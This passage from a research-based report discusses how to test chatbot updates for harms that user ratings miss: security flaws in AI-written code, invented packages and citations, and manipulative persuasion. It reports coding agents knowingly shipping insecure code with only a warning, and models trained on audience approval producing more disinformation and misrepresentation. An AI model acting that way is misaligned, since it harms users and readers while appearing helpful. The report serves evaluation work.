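An average over a changing list of models can't show a regression in any one of them. Veracode's comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 is closer to a release test. The score rose from 68% to 70% overall, from 70% to 85% in Python, and from 50% to 60% on cross-site scripting. It did not change in JavaScript and did not improve in C# or Java. If this comparison used the usual 80 tasks, 20 of them in Python, the Python gain amounts to three tasks and the overall gain to about two. GPT-5.6 Sol must then have failed at least one C# or Java task that GPT-5.5 passed. That is far too few tasks to show whether customers of companies that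 use Java are worse off, but it does suggest where to run a bigger test.

Vonk notes that Veracode's October post recommends a mid-range model with Veracode's scanner over a top model without one. That could well be good advice, but Veracode's commercial interest in selling the scanner deserves some weight.

Tests that check both function and security show worse results. In BaxBench, an academic benchmark, models write the server side of web applications in 392 tasks. According to Andročec's summary, roughly half of the programs that worked were still open to attack. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports that Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report tested four newer models on 200 tasks from two established benchmarks. The models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, up from 44% to 61% for an earlier generation, but only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked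 and avoided the flaw the task was designed to provoke.

For any one of those models, between 57% and 75% of the working programs contained the flaw. That is much higher than Veracode's 38% in October, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the tasks and scoring differ. Kabanov's funding came from Checkmarx, another application security company, which said it had no hand in the design or conclusions. The large jump in working code, which users notice immediately, matters more for spotting a regression because it matches the invented example.

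When a flaw came back in their experiment, Deng and colleagues read the record of the agent's work. In 90 of 434 such runs, about a fifth, the agent had explicitly recognised the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a comment in place of a fix. Only the agent's operator is likely to notice this. A developer could count these cases in every release test as an early signal that takes little effort to collect. They are also easier to fix than cases where the agent misses the risk, since the agent only has to act on what it has already worked out.

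### Counting flaws in published software

Release tests don't measure how many flaws reach the public. To find out, Deng and colleagues searched GitHub, the largest public store of code, for traces of two coding tools, Claude Code and Lovable. They kept the 9,041 projects in which AI had written the first version and at least 90% of both the changes and the lines of code. Almost all were web applications. Of these, 984 were online, and the team audited a random 200.

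Of these applications, 182 (91%) had at least one flaw that the researchers judged exploitable. They rated about two thirds of the flaws high or critical in severity. The most common problem, found in 64% of the applications, was broken access control. This means the program fails to check whether a visitor is allowed to see or change something. One healthcare provider's site exposed a large amount of customer information.

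The audit seems to have been thorough, since two outside researchers reviewed 20 of the applications without seeing its results and found no flaws that it had missed. Its main gap is that Deng and colleagues did not audit comparable websites written by people as a baseline, and they warn against comparing their percentages directly with industry figures collected in another way. Small websites by amateurs were often insecure before chatbots existed. The sample also covers only public projects built with two tools, and a company's private code may get more review.

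Application size complicates comparisons over time. The smallest applications had about two flaws each and the largest about 12, although the largest had far fewer flaws per thousand lines. If a new version of an agent writes longer programs, flaws per application can rise while flaws per line fall. Flaws per application better reflects the risk to a customer whose data is stored in the application.

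Repeating a 200-site audit after every update would be slow. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* instead keeps a continuous count of known flaws linked to AI tools. It starts with published security advisories, including entries in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of software flaws. It then traces each flaw through the project's history to the change that introduced it and looks for signs that an AI tool made that change. AppSec Labs' *ai wrote the code the cve is still yours* lists some of these signs, such as a bot's email address or a line naming an AI tool as co-author.

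The Radar found 6 such flaws in January 2026, 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. The latest total on the project's page is 78 from 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026, including 43 rated high or critical. The lab scanned 46,831 advisories to find the 78 flaws.

The true number is certainly higher than the 78 detected. Only 24% of those advisories came with a fix, the natural starting point for tracing, and many projects remove the signs of AI use. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao of the lab gives the example of OpenClaw, an AI agent program. It had more than 300 advisories and appeared to be largely AI-written, but the lab could confirm AI involvement in only about 20 of them. Zhao estimates that the real total is five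 to ten times the number detected, or roughly 400 to 800. This is an informed guess based on a few such projects, and another project could easily suggest a different multiplier.

The rise from 6 to 35 in two months is very weak evidence that any model got worse. People were writing more code with AI, and a single project can move the total. Five of the ten most recent flaws on the Radar's page were in OpenClaw. Tools that sign their work will also look worse than tools that don't, whatever the quality of their code. Recording which tool wrote what is the obvious remedy. The Radar also includes a flaw only after somebody has found and published it. Deng and colleagues found 1,186 flaws in 200 small applications, but people rarely file advisories about software like a hobbyist's booking site.

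### The developer who inherits the code

Besides customers, muddled code can harm whoever later has to maintain the program. That person may have to spend extra time on it because the first programmer saved some. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, tested this with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. Some participants added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. The researchers then randomly assigned new participants to extend one of those solutions without AI help.

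The second group took about as long, and wrote code of about the same quality, whether or not the code they inherited had been written with an AI assistant. Borg and colleagues found no significant difference, and their analysis suggests that any advantage from the AI-assisted code was small at most. In the first group, using an assistant had saved a median of 30.7% of the time. On this evidence, that saving did not make the next developer's work slower or lower in quality.

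The experiment produced a null result on maintenance and did not test security. It dates from late 2024, when programmers mostly used assistants to complete lines or answer questions. They read and assembled the code themselves. A vibe coder who publishes thousands of lines without reading them is in a different position, and so is whoever takes over the project.

The design is still the best model for a recipient test of code. A developer could have the old and new versions of a chatbot write the same features, then give the code to programmers who don't know which version wrote it. The developer could ask them to extend the code and to find a security flaw it is known to contain. If the programmers trust the new version's tidier code too much, they will find the flaw less often in that code, an effect a scanner can't detect.

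### Packages that do not exist

Programs depend on packages, bundles of ready-made code that programmers download from public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Andročec cites an earlier finding that installing an average npm package means implicitly trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.

Chatbots sometimes invent a package name. Usually the installation fails, the user complains, and the chatbot suggests something else, so ratings can reveal the error. But if an attacker notices the invented name and registers a malicious package under it, later installations succeed. The program may work perfectly while the attacker's code copies passwords in the background, so the user has no reason to complain.

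Invented functions can also fail unnoticed. In one application, Deng and colleagues found a call to an encryption function that does not exist. The call failed, the program's error handling hid the failure, and the application kept storing secrets without effective encryption. The researchers attributed only 13 of the 1,186 flaws they found to inventions of this kind. Inventions that visibly break something get fixed, so nobody has noticed the ones that remain.

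Invented packages are the easiest flaw in this section to test for. The tester extracts every package name from the generated code and its installation instructions, and looks each one up in the registry. An attacker may have already registered an invented name, so the tester should use a copy of the registry's list from before the model's release, or treat very new packages as suspect. In Python, a package's import name can also differ from its registry name, so looking up the import name can make a real package seem invented. An agent that installs packages itself may try an invented name, fail and move on without telling the user. The test has to record every attempt, because an attacker needs only one to succeed.

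The test should count how often each invented name comes up across different prompts and repeated runs. This measures the danger better than the total number of invented names, because an attacker has to guess a name in advance. A model that gives the same invented name to 200 different users is a much better target than one that invents a thousand different names once each. A new version could invent fewer names overall and still be riskier if it repeats them more.

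Package registries can also provide evidence. Every attempt to install a missing package sends a request to a registry, or to a company's local copy of one, and the registry can log the requests that reach it. If thousands of computers suddenly start requesting the same nonexistent package a few days after a model's release, the log gives an estimate of how many an attacker could have reached by registering that name. The requests alone don't establish that a chatbot is responsible, since people mistype names and companies use private packages that aren't in the public registry. But the registry could send the list of names to chatbot developers, who can check whether their models produce them. In the meantime, it can reserve the name so that no attacker can register it.

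## Finding invented citations before and after they reach readers

A cited work either exists or it doesn't, so an invented citation is easier to check for than a security flaw, a false belief or a gap in a student's knowledge. Anyone with access to the right database can check, even without seeing the conversation that produced the citation.

Chatbot users have little reason to check the references in text they asked for, because invented ones usually look plausible. In a 2025 article on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references did not exist. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that each invented reference suited the article's narrow topic, named real urologists and gave a plausible date. A chatbot user skimming such a list would probably give it a thumbs up, but a doctor who relied on the article would greatly overestimate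 the evidence behind it.

### Matching a citation to a real work

Software does most of the checking. It splits each reference into authors, title, journal, year and any identifier, such as a DOI (the permanent code publishers attach to an article). It then searches bibliographic databases for similar titles and scores the closest match. A person then reviews a sample of the results, which should include high, medium and low scores.

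Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, scored how closely citations matched real articles, from 0 to 100. The title contributes up to 60 points, and the authors and year up to 20 each. The title's score depends on the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. Suppose a chatbot gives the right authors and year for a real article but gets two of the eight words in its title wrong. The titles share six of ten distinct words, which earns 36 points, for a total of 76. Naser's main results count everything below 80 as invented, so they would count this citation as invented even though the article exists.

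Gaps in databases also cause false alarms, in which a checker counts a real work as invented. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) had AI models check excerpts from court briefs. The excerpts contained 132 correct citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions, failed to find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as invented, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. The stronger models tended to search elsewhere before deciding.

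The opposite error is a miss, in which an invented work passes as real. This can happen when the cut-off is low and a real article has a similar title, or when the invented work is already in the database. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that have no publication behind them and appear only because other papers cite them. Their procedure accepts a reference if Google Scholar shows several papers citing the same title, so it would miss an invented work that enough authors had copied. A stricter rule would require a record of the work itself, such as the publisher's page. Legal databases have a similar problem when judges' rulings quote invented cases, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how the databases represent these cases.

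As with code scanners, false alarms distort a release test if they are more common for one version. If a new version cites obscure works more often, the databases will lack more of its real citations, and it will look worse than it is. The reviewer should therefore check a separate sample from each version.

### Comparing two versions of a chatbot

Naser's audit works as a release test because it gave the same requests to older and newer models from the same company. Naser asked ten models for the most influential papers and the most significant recent papers on each of 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, and told them to cite only papers they were confident existed. The models produced 69,557 citations, which Naser looked up in three databases.

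With a cut-off of 80, the share of invented citations rose from 48.8% in Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% in Haiku 4.5, but fell from 45.3% in GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% in GPT-5-mini. All four are small models, and they generated the citations without searching the web.

These rates are much too high. A different AI model, which could search the web, reviewed 225 of the citations. All 75 that had scored 80 or more were real, but so were 71 of the 75 that had scored between 65 and 79. Of the 75 with lower scores, which Naser had classed as invented by either standard, 8 were real. A cut-off of 65 is therefore much more accurate than one of 80.

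| Model | Citations given | Invented, cut-off 80 | Invented, cut-off 65 | Number invented, cut-off 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% | 1,490 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% | 1,559 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% | 1,305 |
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% | 331 |

Haiku still gets worse with the lower cut-off, but by 3.6 percentage points instead of 8. If the errors that the review found were equally common in all four models, the corrected figures are about 19% and 22% for the Haiku models and 16% and 8% for the OpenAI models.

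Another problem with the percentages is that they include papers the models chose from a supplied list of real ones in part of the experiment. A model that adds few papers of its own can therefore get a low rate of invented citations largely by copying from the list. GPT-5-mini gave fewer than half as many citations as GPT-4o-mini, so copying may account for some of its low rate.

The number of invented citations is a better guide, since every model answered the same prompts. On that measure, GPT-5-mini's improvement is larger, a fall of 75%, and Haiku 4.5's regression nearly disappears, with a rise of only 5%. Haiku 4.5 mainly gave fewer real citations, so readers of its lists would see about as many invented works as before.

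Naser reports that the rise in Haiku's rate was consistent across fields and types of request. But the true margins of error are probably wider than the published ones, which treat every citation as independent even though each Haiku model gave around 70 on every topic. Naser suggests that changes to safety training or training data might explain the rise, or that Anthropic may not have been testing citation accuracy, but the audit's results don't show which explanation is right.

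Naser also concludes that models invent citations only when someone asks for citations, because none appeared in 3,030 answers to control prompts. But those prompts told the models not to cite anything, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a campaigner asks for a policy briefing and the chatbot adds references without being asked.

Liu and colleagues used more realistic requests. They collected court filings that contained invented citations, worked out what the filers had probably asked for, and wrote 92 prompts to match. They gave these to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. They then checked more than 8,000 citations against CourtListener and Westlaw, a commercial legal database. They counted a citation as invented if the case did not exist, or if the name belonged to one case and the volume and page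 numbers to another.

The share of invented citations fell from around 25% in the early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% in the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1. An increase that large would arise by chance about one time in a thousand. The prompts came from filings where earlier chatbots had failed, so they may exaggerate the older models' error rates, but that can't explain why a newer model did worse. This is strong evidence that a widely used product got worse.

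Newer models also put more citations in each document. If 5% of citations are invented and errors are independent, a brief with ten citations has a 40% chance of containing at least one invented citation, and a brief with 20 has a 64% chance. The opposing lawyer also has twice as many citations to check, even though the error rate hasn't changed. A release test should therefore report both the share of citations that are invented and the share of documents that contain at least one.

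The developer should test the chatbot with and without web search if users can use it either way. Search probably reduces invented citations but doesn't eliminate errors. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article in which Magesh and colleagues found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering.

### Estimating inventions from the excess over baseline

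In the largest count so far of invented citations in real papers, Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four archives. Three hold preprints, papers that authors share before journal review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds published biomedical articles.

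A title search matched 95.1% of the references. The team then used GPT-4o-mini to remove references to nonacademic sources and repair titles that the software had split wrongly. This left 1.54% unmatched, some of which were then found in Google Scholar.

Some of the remaining references were real but contained errors or were missing from the databases. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, told Nature that authors were misspelling names and getting titles, years and DOIs wrong long before chatbots existed. Checking every remaining reference by hand would have been impractical, so Zhao and colleagues estimated how many there would have been without chatbots and subtracted that from the actual number to get the excess over baseline.

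Suppose papers in an archive contained 100,000 references a month before chatbots, and 1,000 of them, or 1%, had no match. Later the archive grows to 150,000 references a month, and 1,950 have no match. At the old rate, 1,500 would have had no match, so the excess is 450, or 0.3% of all references. Subtracting 1,000 from 1,950 would give 950, more than twice the actual excess, because it ignores the archive's growth.

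The calculation does not identify which of the 1,950 references are the 450 invented ones. Each has, on average, a 23% chance of being invented, so it would be unfair to accuse an author on this basis. The result is also sensitive to the baseline. If the ordinary error rate had risen from 1% to 1.1% for some other reason, the excess would be 300, a third lower.

In the actual data, the unmatched rate was fairly stable until late 2022. It then rose, with the steepest increase starting in mid-2024. By August 2025 the excess had reached these levels:

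| Archive | Excess as a share of references | Estimated invented citations that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate that there were 146,932 invented citations across the four archives in 2025. Their data ended in August, so they assumed that the trends continued through December. They consider the estimate conservative because their matching tolerated misspellings and formatting errors.

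Chatbots are the most likely cause. Within arXiv, the excess was higher in fields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and individual papers followed the same pattern. A general decline in authors' care with references would not obviously produce it.

Most of the invented citations were scattered among otherwise normal papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. So readers can't protect themselves just by avoiding papers that look bad.

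Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected and found that, by August 2025, rejected manuscripts contained invented citations at 4.5 times the rate of accepted ones. But arXiv accepts many more manuscripts than it rejects, so an estimated 78.8% of invented citations still got through. The moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so they probably rejected these manuscripts for other faults.

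Journals were little better at catching invented citations. The team compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions in PubMed Central, and found that 85.3% of the invented citations in the preprints remained after peer review and editing.

### Why another audit found far fewer

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published a second large audit in *The Lancet*. It covered nearly 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to February 2026 and found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. One paper in 2,828 contained an invented reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

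About one in 24,000 of the 97.1 million references that Topaz and colleagues verified was invented. Zhao and colleagues' rate for the same archive in August 2025 was about one in 370. Part of the gap arises because the Topaz average includes 2023, when invented references were rare. By the end of 2025, the rate in the Topaz audit had risen to 51.3 invented references per 10,000 papers, or about one in 7,600 references, given about 39 verified references per paper. That is still only about a twentieth of Zhao and colleagues' rate.

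The two teams' results probably differ so much because they started from different parts of the reference. As CIDRAP explains, Topaz and colleagues looked up each reference's identifier and compared the record with the details in the citing paper. This works well when a chatbot attaches a real article's DOI to an invented title. But an invented article often has no working identifier, and Topaz and colleagues left about 29 million of their 126 million references unverified, presumably including many of the invented ones. Zhao and colleagues searched by title, so they could also check references without identifiers.

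The studies also define invented references differently. Topaz and colleagues called a reference invented only after failing to find it in four databases. They put their system's precision at 91%, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 references may be real. Zhao and colleagues' excess is a statistical estimate and may include some real works whose titles a chatbot garbled too badly to match. Their figure is probably closer to the total number of invented references in the literature, but the Topaz audit is more useful to editors, who need to know which papers to correct.

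Starting from identifiers could also distort the trend. If newer chatbots more often attach a working DOI to the citations they invent, perhaps because they can search the web, the audit will find more invented citations even if chatbots produce no more of them. Reviewers could test this by checking a random sample of each year's unverified references.

Outside experts had other criticisms. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the team had validated its AI system on 500 records but published few details of the method. Hosseini objected that the audit weighted incidental references the same as those that support a paper's conclusions. This matters for measuring harm, because an invented reference for a drug's effectiveness could affect patients, whereas one in a sentence of historical background probably won't. The audit found that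 review articles, which doctors often use to choose treatments, were 57% more likely than other papers to contain an invented reference.

Neither audit identifies the model behind any citation. A paper usually takes 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, according to Topaz and colleagues, and authors may have used several chatbots in that time. The counts could also be rising because authors are using chatbots more, rather than because the chatbots are getting worse.

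### Court filings, official reports and who noticed

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline, lawyers filed a brief in New York that cited at least six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. When the airline's lawyers and the court challenged the citations, the lawyers who had filed the brief produced copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented. In June 2023 the judge ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. The case is an early entry in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of rulings from around the world that deal with AI-invented material.

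*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database had 2,334 cases by late November 2026. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Damien Charlotin, the lawyer and data scientist who runs the database, largely credits better models and tools for the decline.

That explanation is plausible, but the count includes only cases where a court noticed the problem and wrote about it. Lawyers may also be checking their work more carefully, and judges may be less inclined to discuss a problem that is no longer new. The counts for recent quarters could still rise as Charlotin finds more rulings. The fall is also small compared with the earlier growth. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 207 US entries involving lawyers in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to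 early October.

The database contains little information about which chatbots are responsible. Vaquill found that only 117 of 587 US entries involving lawyers included the name of a tool. About half of those listed ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 listed a product designed for lawyers. ChatGPT's share could be due to its widespread use, so this isn't evidence that it invents more cases than its competitors.

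In court, the other side has a strong reason to check citations. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes two New York cases, *LeTennier* and *Flycatcher*, in which opposing lawyers found the false citations. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, analysed 114 US cases from Charlotin's database in which the evidence of inaccuracies came from opposing lawyers, the court's own investigation or both.

Opposing lawyers don't always notice invented citations. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) recounts that in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, the opposing lawyers learned of the citations only after the California appeal court had issued an order about them, and that the court refused to make the offending side pay those lawyers. In *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, the court itself found many erroneous citations in a brief, according to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*.

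People who never used the chatbot do much of the time-consuming work of checking citations. An Illinois court ordered a law firm and one of its partners to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that had discovered their false citations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. Such awards give a rough idea of the cost of one incident, but they are a poor guide to the average because many cases end with a warning and no payment.

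Most people who submit these filings have no lawyer, and many can't afford a commercial legal database. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the Free Law Project, the nonprofit that runs CourtListener. These tools can catch many invented citations before anyone files them, although a case missing from the free database may still exist.

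No opposing lawyer checks the citations in scientific papers and official reports, so finding invented ones depends more on chance. Retraction Watch reported in late 2025 that a World Bank paper on obesity trends contained at least 14 invented references. It also describes a librarian who found that 12 of the 14 references in an article on bowel surgery did not exist. Zhao and colleagues mention a prominent US government report on children's health that also contained false citations. When Topaz and colleagues finished their audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers.

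### Real works that do not support the claim

A citation can pass every check described so far and still mislead if the work exists but doesn't say what the chatbot claims. Hosseini told Retraction Watch that inaccurate, biased or incomplete citations are a bigger problem than invented ones, and Zhao and colleagues consider unsupported claims more common than nonexistent titles.

Liu and colleagues tested how well GPT-5, with access to legal databases and web search, finds different kinds of citation errors. They took excerpts from court briefs written before ChatGPT, planted errors in half of them and added examples of AI-written case summaries. GPT-5 found every nonexistent case and every mismatched case name. It also found 95% of the altered quotations and 83% of the misrepresented cases, but only 53% of the wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack the official page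 numbering.

Only 41% of the passages GPT-5 flagged contained an error. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 was right in 76% of its flags but found only 63% of the errors, compared with GPT-5's 84%. In ordinary briefs, where errors are presumably rarer than in this test, a larger share of the flags would be false. *Is this Citation on Point?* argues that such tools can still save lawyers time if they clearly separate the easy cases from those that need careful reading.

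To compare versions before a release, the developer could draw a few hundred citations from each, hide which version produced them, and have specialists check the cited passages. They would sort the citations into works that don't exist, real works that don't support the claim, and real works that do. Suppose an update adds web search and cuts nonexistent works from 10 in every 100 citations to 2, but raises unsupported claims from 10 to 20. A database lookup would show a large improvement, even though the total number of bad citations had risen from 20 to 22 in every 100. Readers searching for the titles could expose only 2 of those, down from 10.

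## Measuring what persuasive text does to its readers

Suppose a campaigner against a new housing estate asks a chatbot for an email to ten thousand residents. The chatbot writes a confident draft warning that traffic through the village will double, although the council's own documents predict a rise of 15%. The campaigner gives the draft a thumbs up because that warning is its most persuasive line, and would like a more careful draft less, even though the warning misleads the residents.

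A fact-checker can establish that the claim is false, but only a recipient test can show how many residents are likely to believe it.

Changing people's minds isn't harmful in itself. An accurate email might persuade even more residents, and it would leave them better informed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which gives people facts and reasons they can weigh, from manipulation, which bypasses their reasoning by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. It also separates the harm of the attempt from the harm of the result, since a manipulative message can fail.

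A team at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants discussed a question about public policy, finance or health with the model, while others read information cards. The researchers gave the model a hidden aim and, in some conversations, also told it to use manipulative tactics. How often the model used such tactics did not consistently predict how many people it swayed. Developers therefore have to measure changed opinions, deceptive tactics and factual accuracy separately, because they can't infer a text's effect on readers from the number of emotional appeals in it, or infer that a text was dishonest because it changed opinions.

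DeepMind published earlier results from this work when it released Gemini 3 Pro, so at least one developer already runs human experiments of this kind. But DeepMind's participants chatted with the model themselves, whereas the residents only receive an email.

### Writers prefer text that misrepresents them

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies in Britain of how AI-assisted writing affects readers. The researchers recruited 2,939 writers, 11,091 readers who judged the writers from their text, and another 8,798 readers for experiments on trust and persuasion.

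In the main study, 1,501 writers each rated their agreement with three political statements from 0 to 100. For every statement, they also listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Then one of three models from mid-2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o) wrote its own paragraph from the rating, the list or the writer's paragraph. The writers could edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23% of the time, and most of the edits were minor. In 63% of cases they preferred the AI paragraph to their own, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better.

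Readers who didn't know that AI was involved rated writers as more extreme (+4.5 points on a 100-point scale), more confident (+7.8), clearer (+9.5) and much more informative (+23.4) when the paragraphs were AI-assisted. They also thought the writers were more optimistic, better educated and richer. The least confident-sounding writers gained 18 points in perceived confidence, while those who already sounded confident gained fewer than three.

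Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of the writers with the writers' descriptions of themselves, and found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate. This suggests that the AI was not just helping inarticulate people say what they really thought.

When asked how acceptable they would find different effects, the writers gave an average of 81 out of 100 to seeming clearer but only 35 to seeming more extreme. They still approved the paragraphs. To test whether writers had overlooked this effect, the researchers showed some of a new group of 669 writers a pop-up warning, which in some versions was about AI's tendency to make opinions look more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the text or preferred it to their own.

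The next study, with 769 new writers, tried to fix the models instead. Adding an instruction to preserve the writer's position made little difference. The paragraphs still made writers look 6.2 points more extreme, compared with 7.4 without the instruction, and the difference could be due to chance. A more elaborate method worked better. It used two reward models, one trained to predict how extreme readers would find an AI paragraph, and the other to predict how extreme they would find the writer's own paragraph, based on the list of reasons. The system then generated several candidate paragraphs and chose the one that came closest to the writer's own position.

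This cut the distortion from 7.4 points to 3.4. It also cut how often writers preferred the AI paragraph, from 58.9% to 48.8%. A developer that compared the two systems by users' choices would have rejected the one that represented users more faithfully. Vanity doesn't fully explain the drop in preference, since the selected paragraphs also seemed less clear, and clarity is good for readers too. But readers tend to perceive confidence, clarity and extremity together, so it is hard to remove what misleads them without also removing something the writer likes.

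### More trust and more changed minds

A wrong impression of a stranger may not matter much unless it changes what the reader does. To test whether it does, Röttger and colleagues gave 802 readers 20 pence at a time and asked how much of it they would entrust to the writer of a paragraph. They told readers that the writer would receive triple that amount and could send some back. Readers entrusted 1.56 pence more to writers of AI-assisted paragraphs. The gap was 0.58 pence where AI had changed readers' impressions of the writer least and 2.49 pence where it had changed them most.

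The last study measured persuasion in 7,996 readers. Each gave an opinion on five topics, using a 100-point scale, before and after reading a paragraph on each topic. AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further towards the writer's side than paragraphs the same writers had produced alone. This advantage, too, was concentrated in the high-distortion pairs, where it was 2.87 points. The low-distortion pairs showed no significant difference.

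Röttger and colleagues take this as a sign that the distortion itself is responsible. It would be an odd coincidence otherwise, but the design can't prove that the distortion is the cause.

They sorted the pairs by distortion after the fact, and distortion was greatest where the writer's own paragraph was weak. Some of the AI advantage in the high-distortion pairs may therefore reflect that weakness.

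Neither result measures harm. In the trust experiment, the researchers paid back one and a half times whatever readers had entrusted, so the more trusting readers earned more. An opinion shift of 1.41 points can come from a sound argument as well as a false one.

### Training on the audience's choices

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) shows why collecting ratings from recipients as well as users may not solve the problem. El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience when selling products, promoting election candidates and posting about news events. For each product, candidate or event, the model wrote competing messages, and the audience picked a favourite. One training method used only the winning messages, while the other also taught the model to predict the audience's comments.

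The abstract doesn't make the scale of the effects clear, and the audience, which it does describe as simulated, consisted of 20 characters played by GPT-4o-mini. Another model, GPT-4o, then looked for harmful content in messages about 1,024 new items per setting. With the second training method, the shares of messages it flagged changed as follows:

| Setting and type of content | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
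|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populism | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

The most striking figure in the abstract, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. The abstract omits that Llama's disinformation fell by 28.9% in the same setting. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more deceptive sales pitches in 1,024, and the abstract pairs it with a sales gain from the other training method. The election figures combine one model's gain in votes with the other model's harms.

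The results were even weaker when El and Zou replaced the characters' biographies with demographic profiles. Misrepresentation and populism still rose on average, but election disinformation did not, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

In one comparison, real people chose the trained Llama model's sales pitch over the original model's in 520 of 925 cases (56%). This is close to the result with simulated customers, which suggests that the gains in appeal were real, at least for sales.

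Training on an audience's approval can make a model less honest, though it doesn't always. In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, though the material wasn't in the product description. A shopper who likes that pitch would rate it highly, because recipients, like users, can't base their ratings on facts they don't know.

### When persuasion rises and accuracy falls

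*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing an actual model update. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. Two of the models were versions of GPT-4o from August 2024 and March 2025 that differed only in OpenAI's later stages of training. The newer version was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive in a direct comparison, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

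The team also trained models specifically to persuade. They built a reward model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, and used it to choose among at least 12 candidates at each turn. With open Llama models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Training the same models to imitate successful conversations instead raised accuracy by 4.9 points, with no significant gain in persuasion.

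The models persuaded people mostly by giving them a lot of information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and models that made more claims tended to get more of them wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that conversations contained an average of 5.6 claims across all conditions, 16.0% of them inaccurate. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, they contained 22.1 claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The number of inaccurate claims per conversation therefore rose about sevenfold, from roughly 0.9 to 6.6, while the percentage less than doubled.

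The false claims don't seem to be why the text persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. This suggests that developers could remove false claims without making the text less persuasive. Extremity and confidence look harder to separate from persuasiveness.

An experiment from October 2026 makes it less clear which training matters. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model first on conspiracy websites, which stopped it refusing requests, then on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments. They assigned 835 Americans to read texts on ten political issues from one of the three resulting models, from GPT-4 or from a neutral source.

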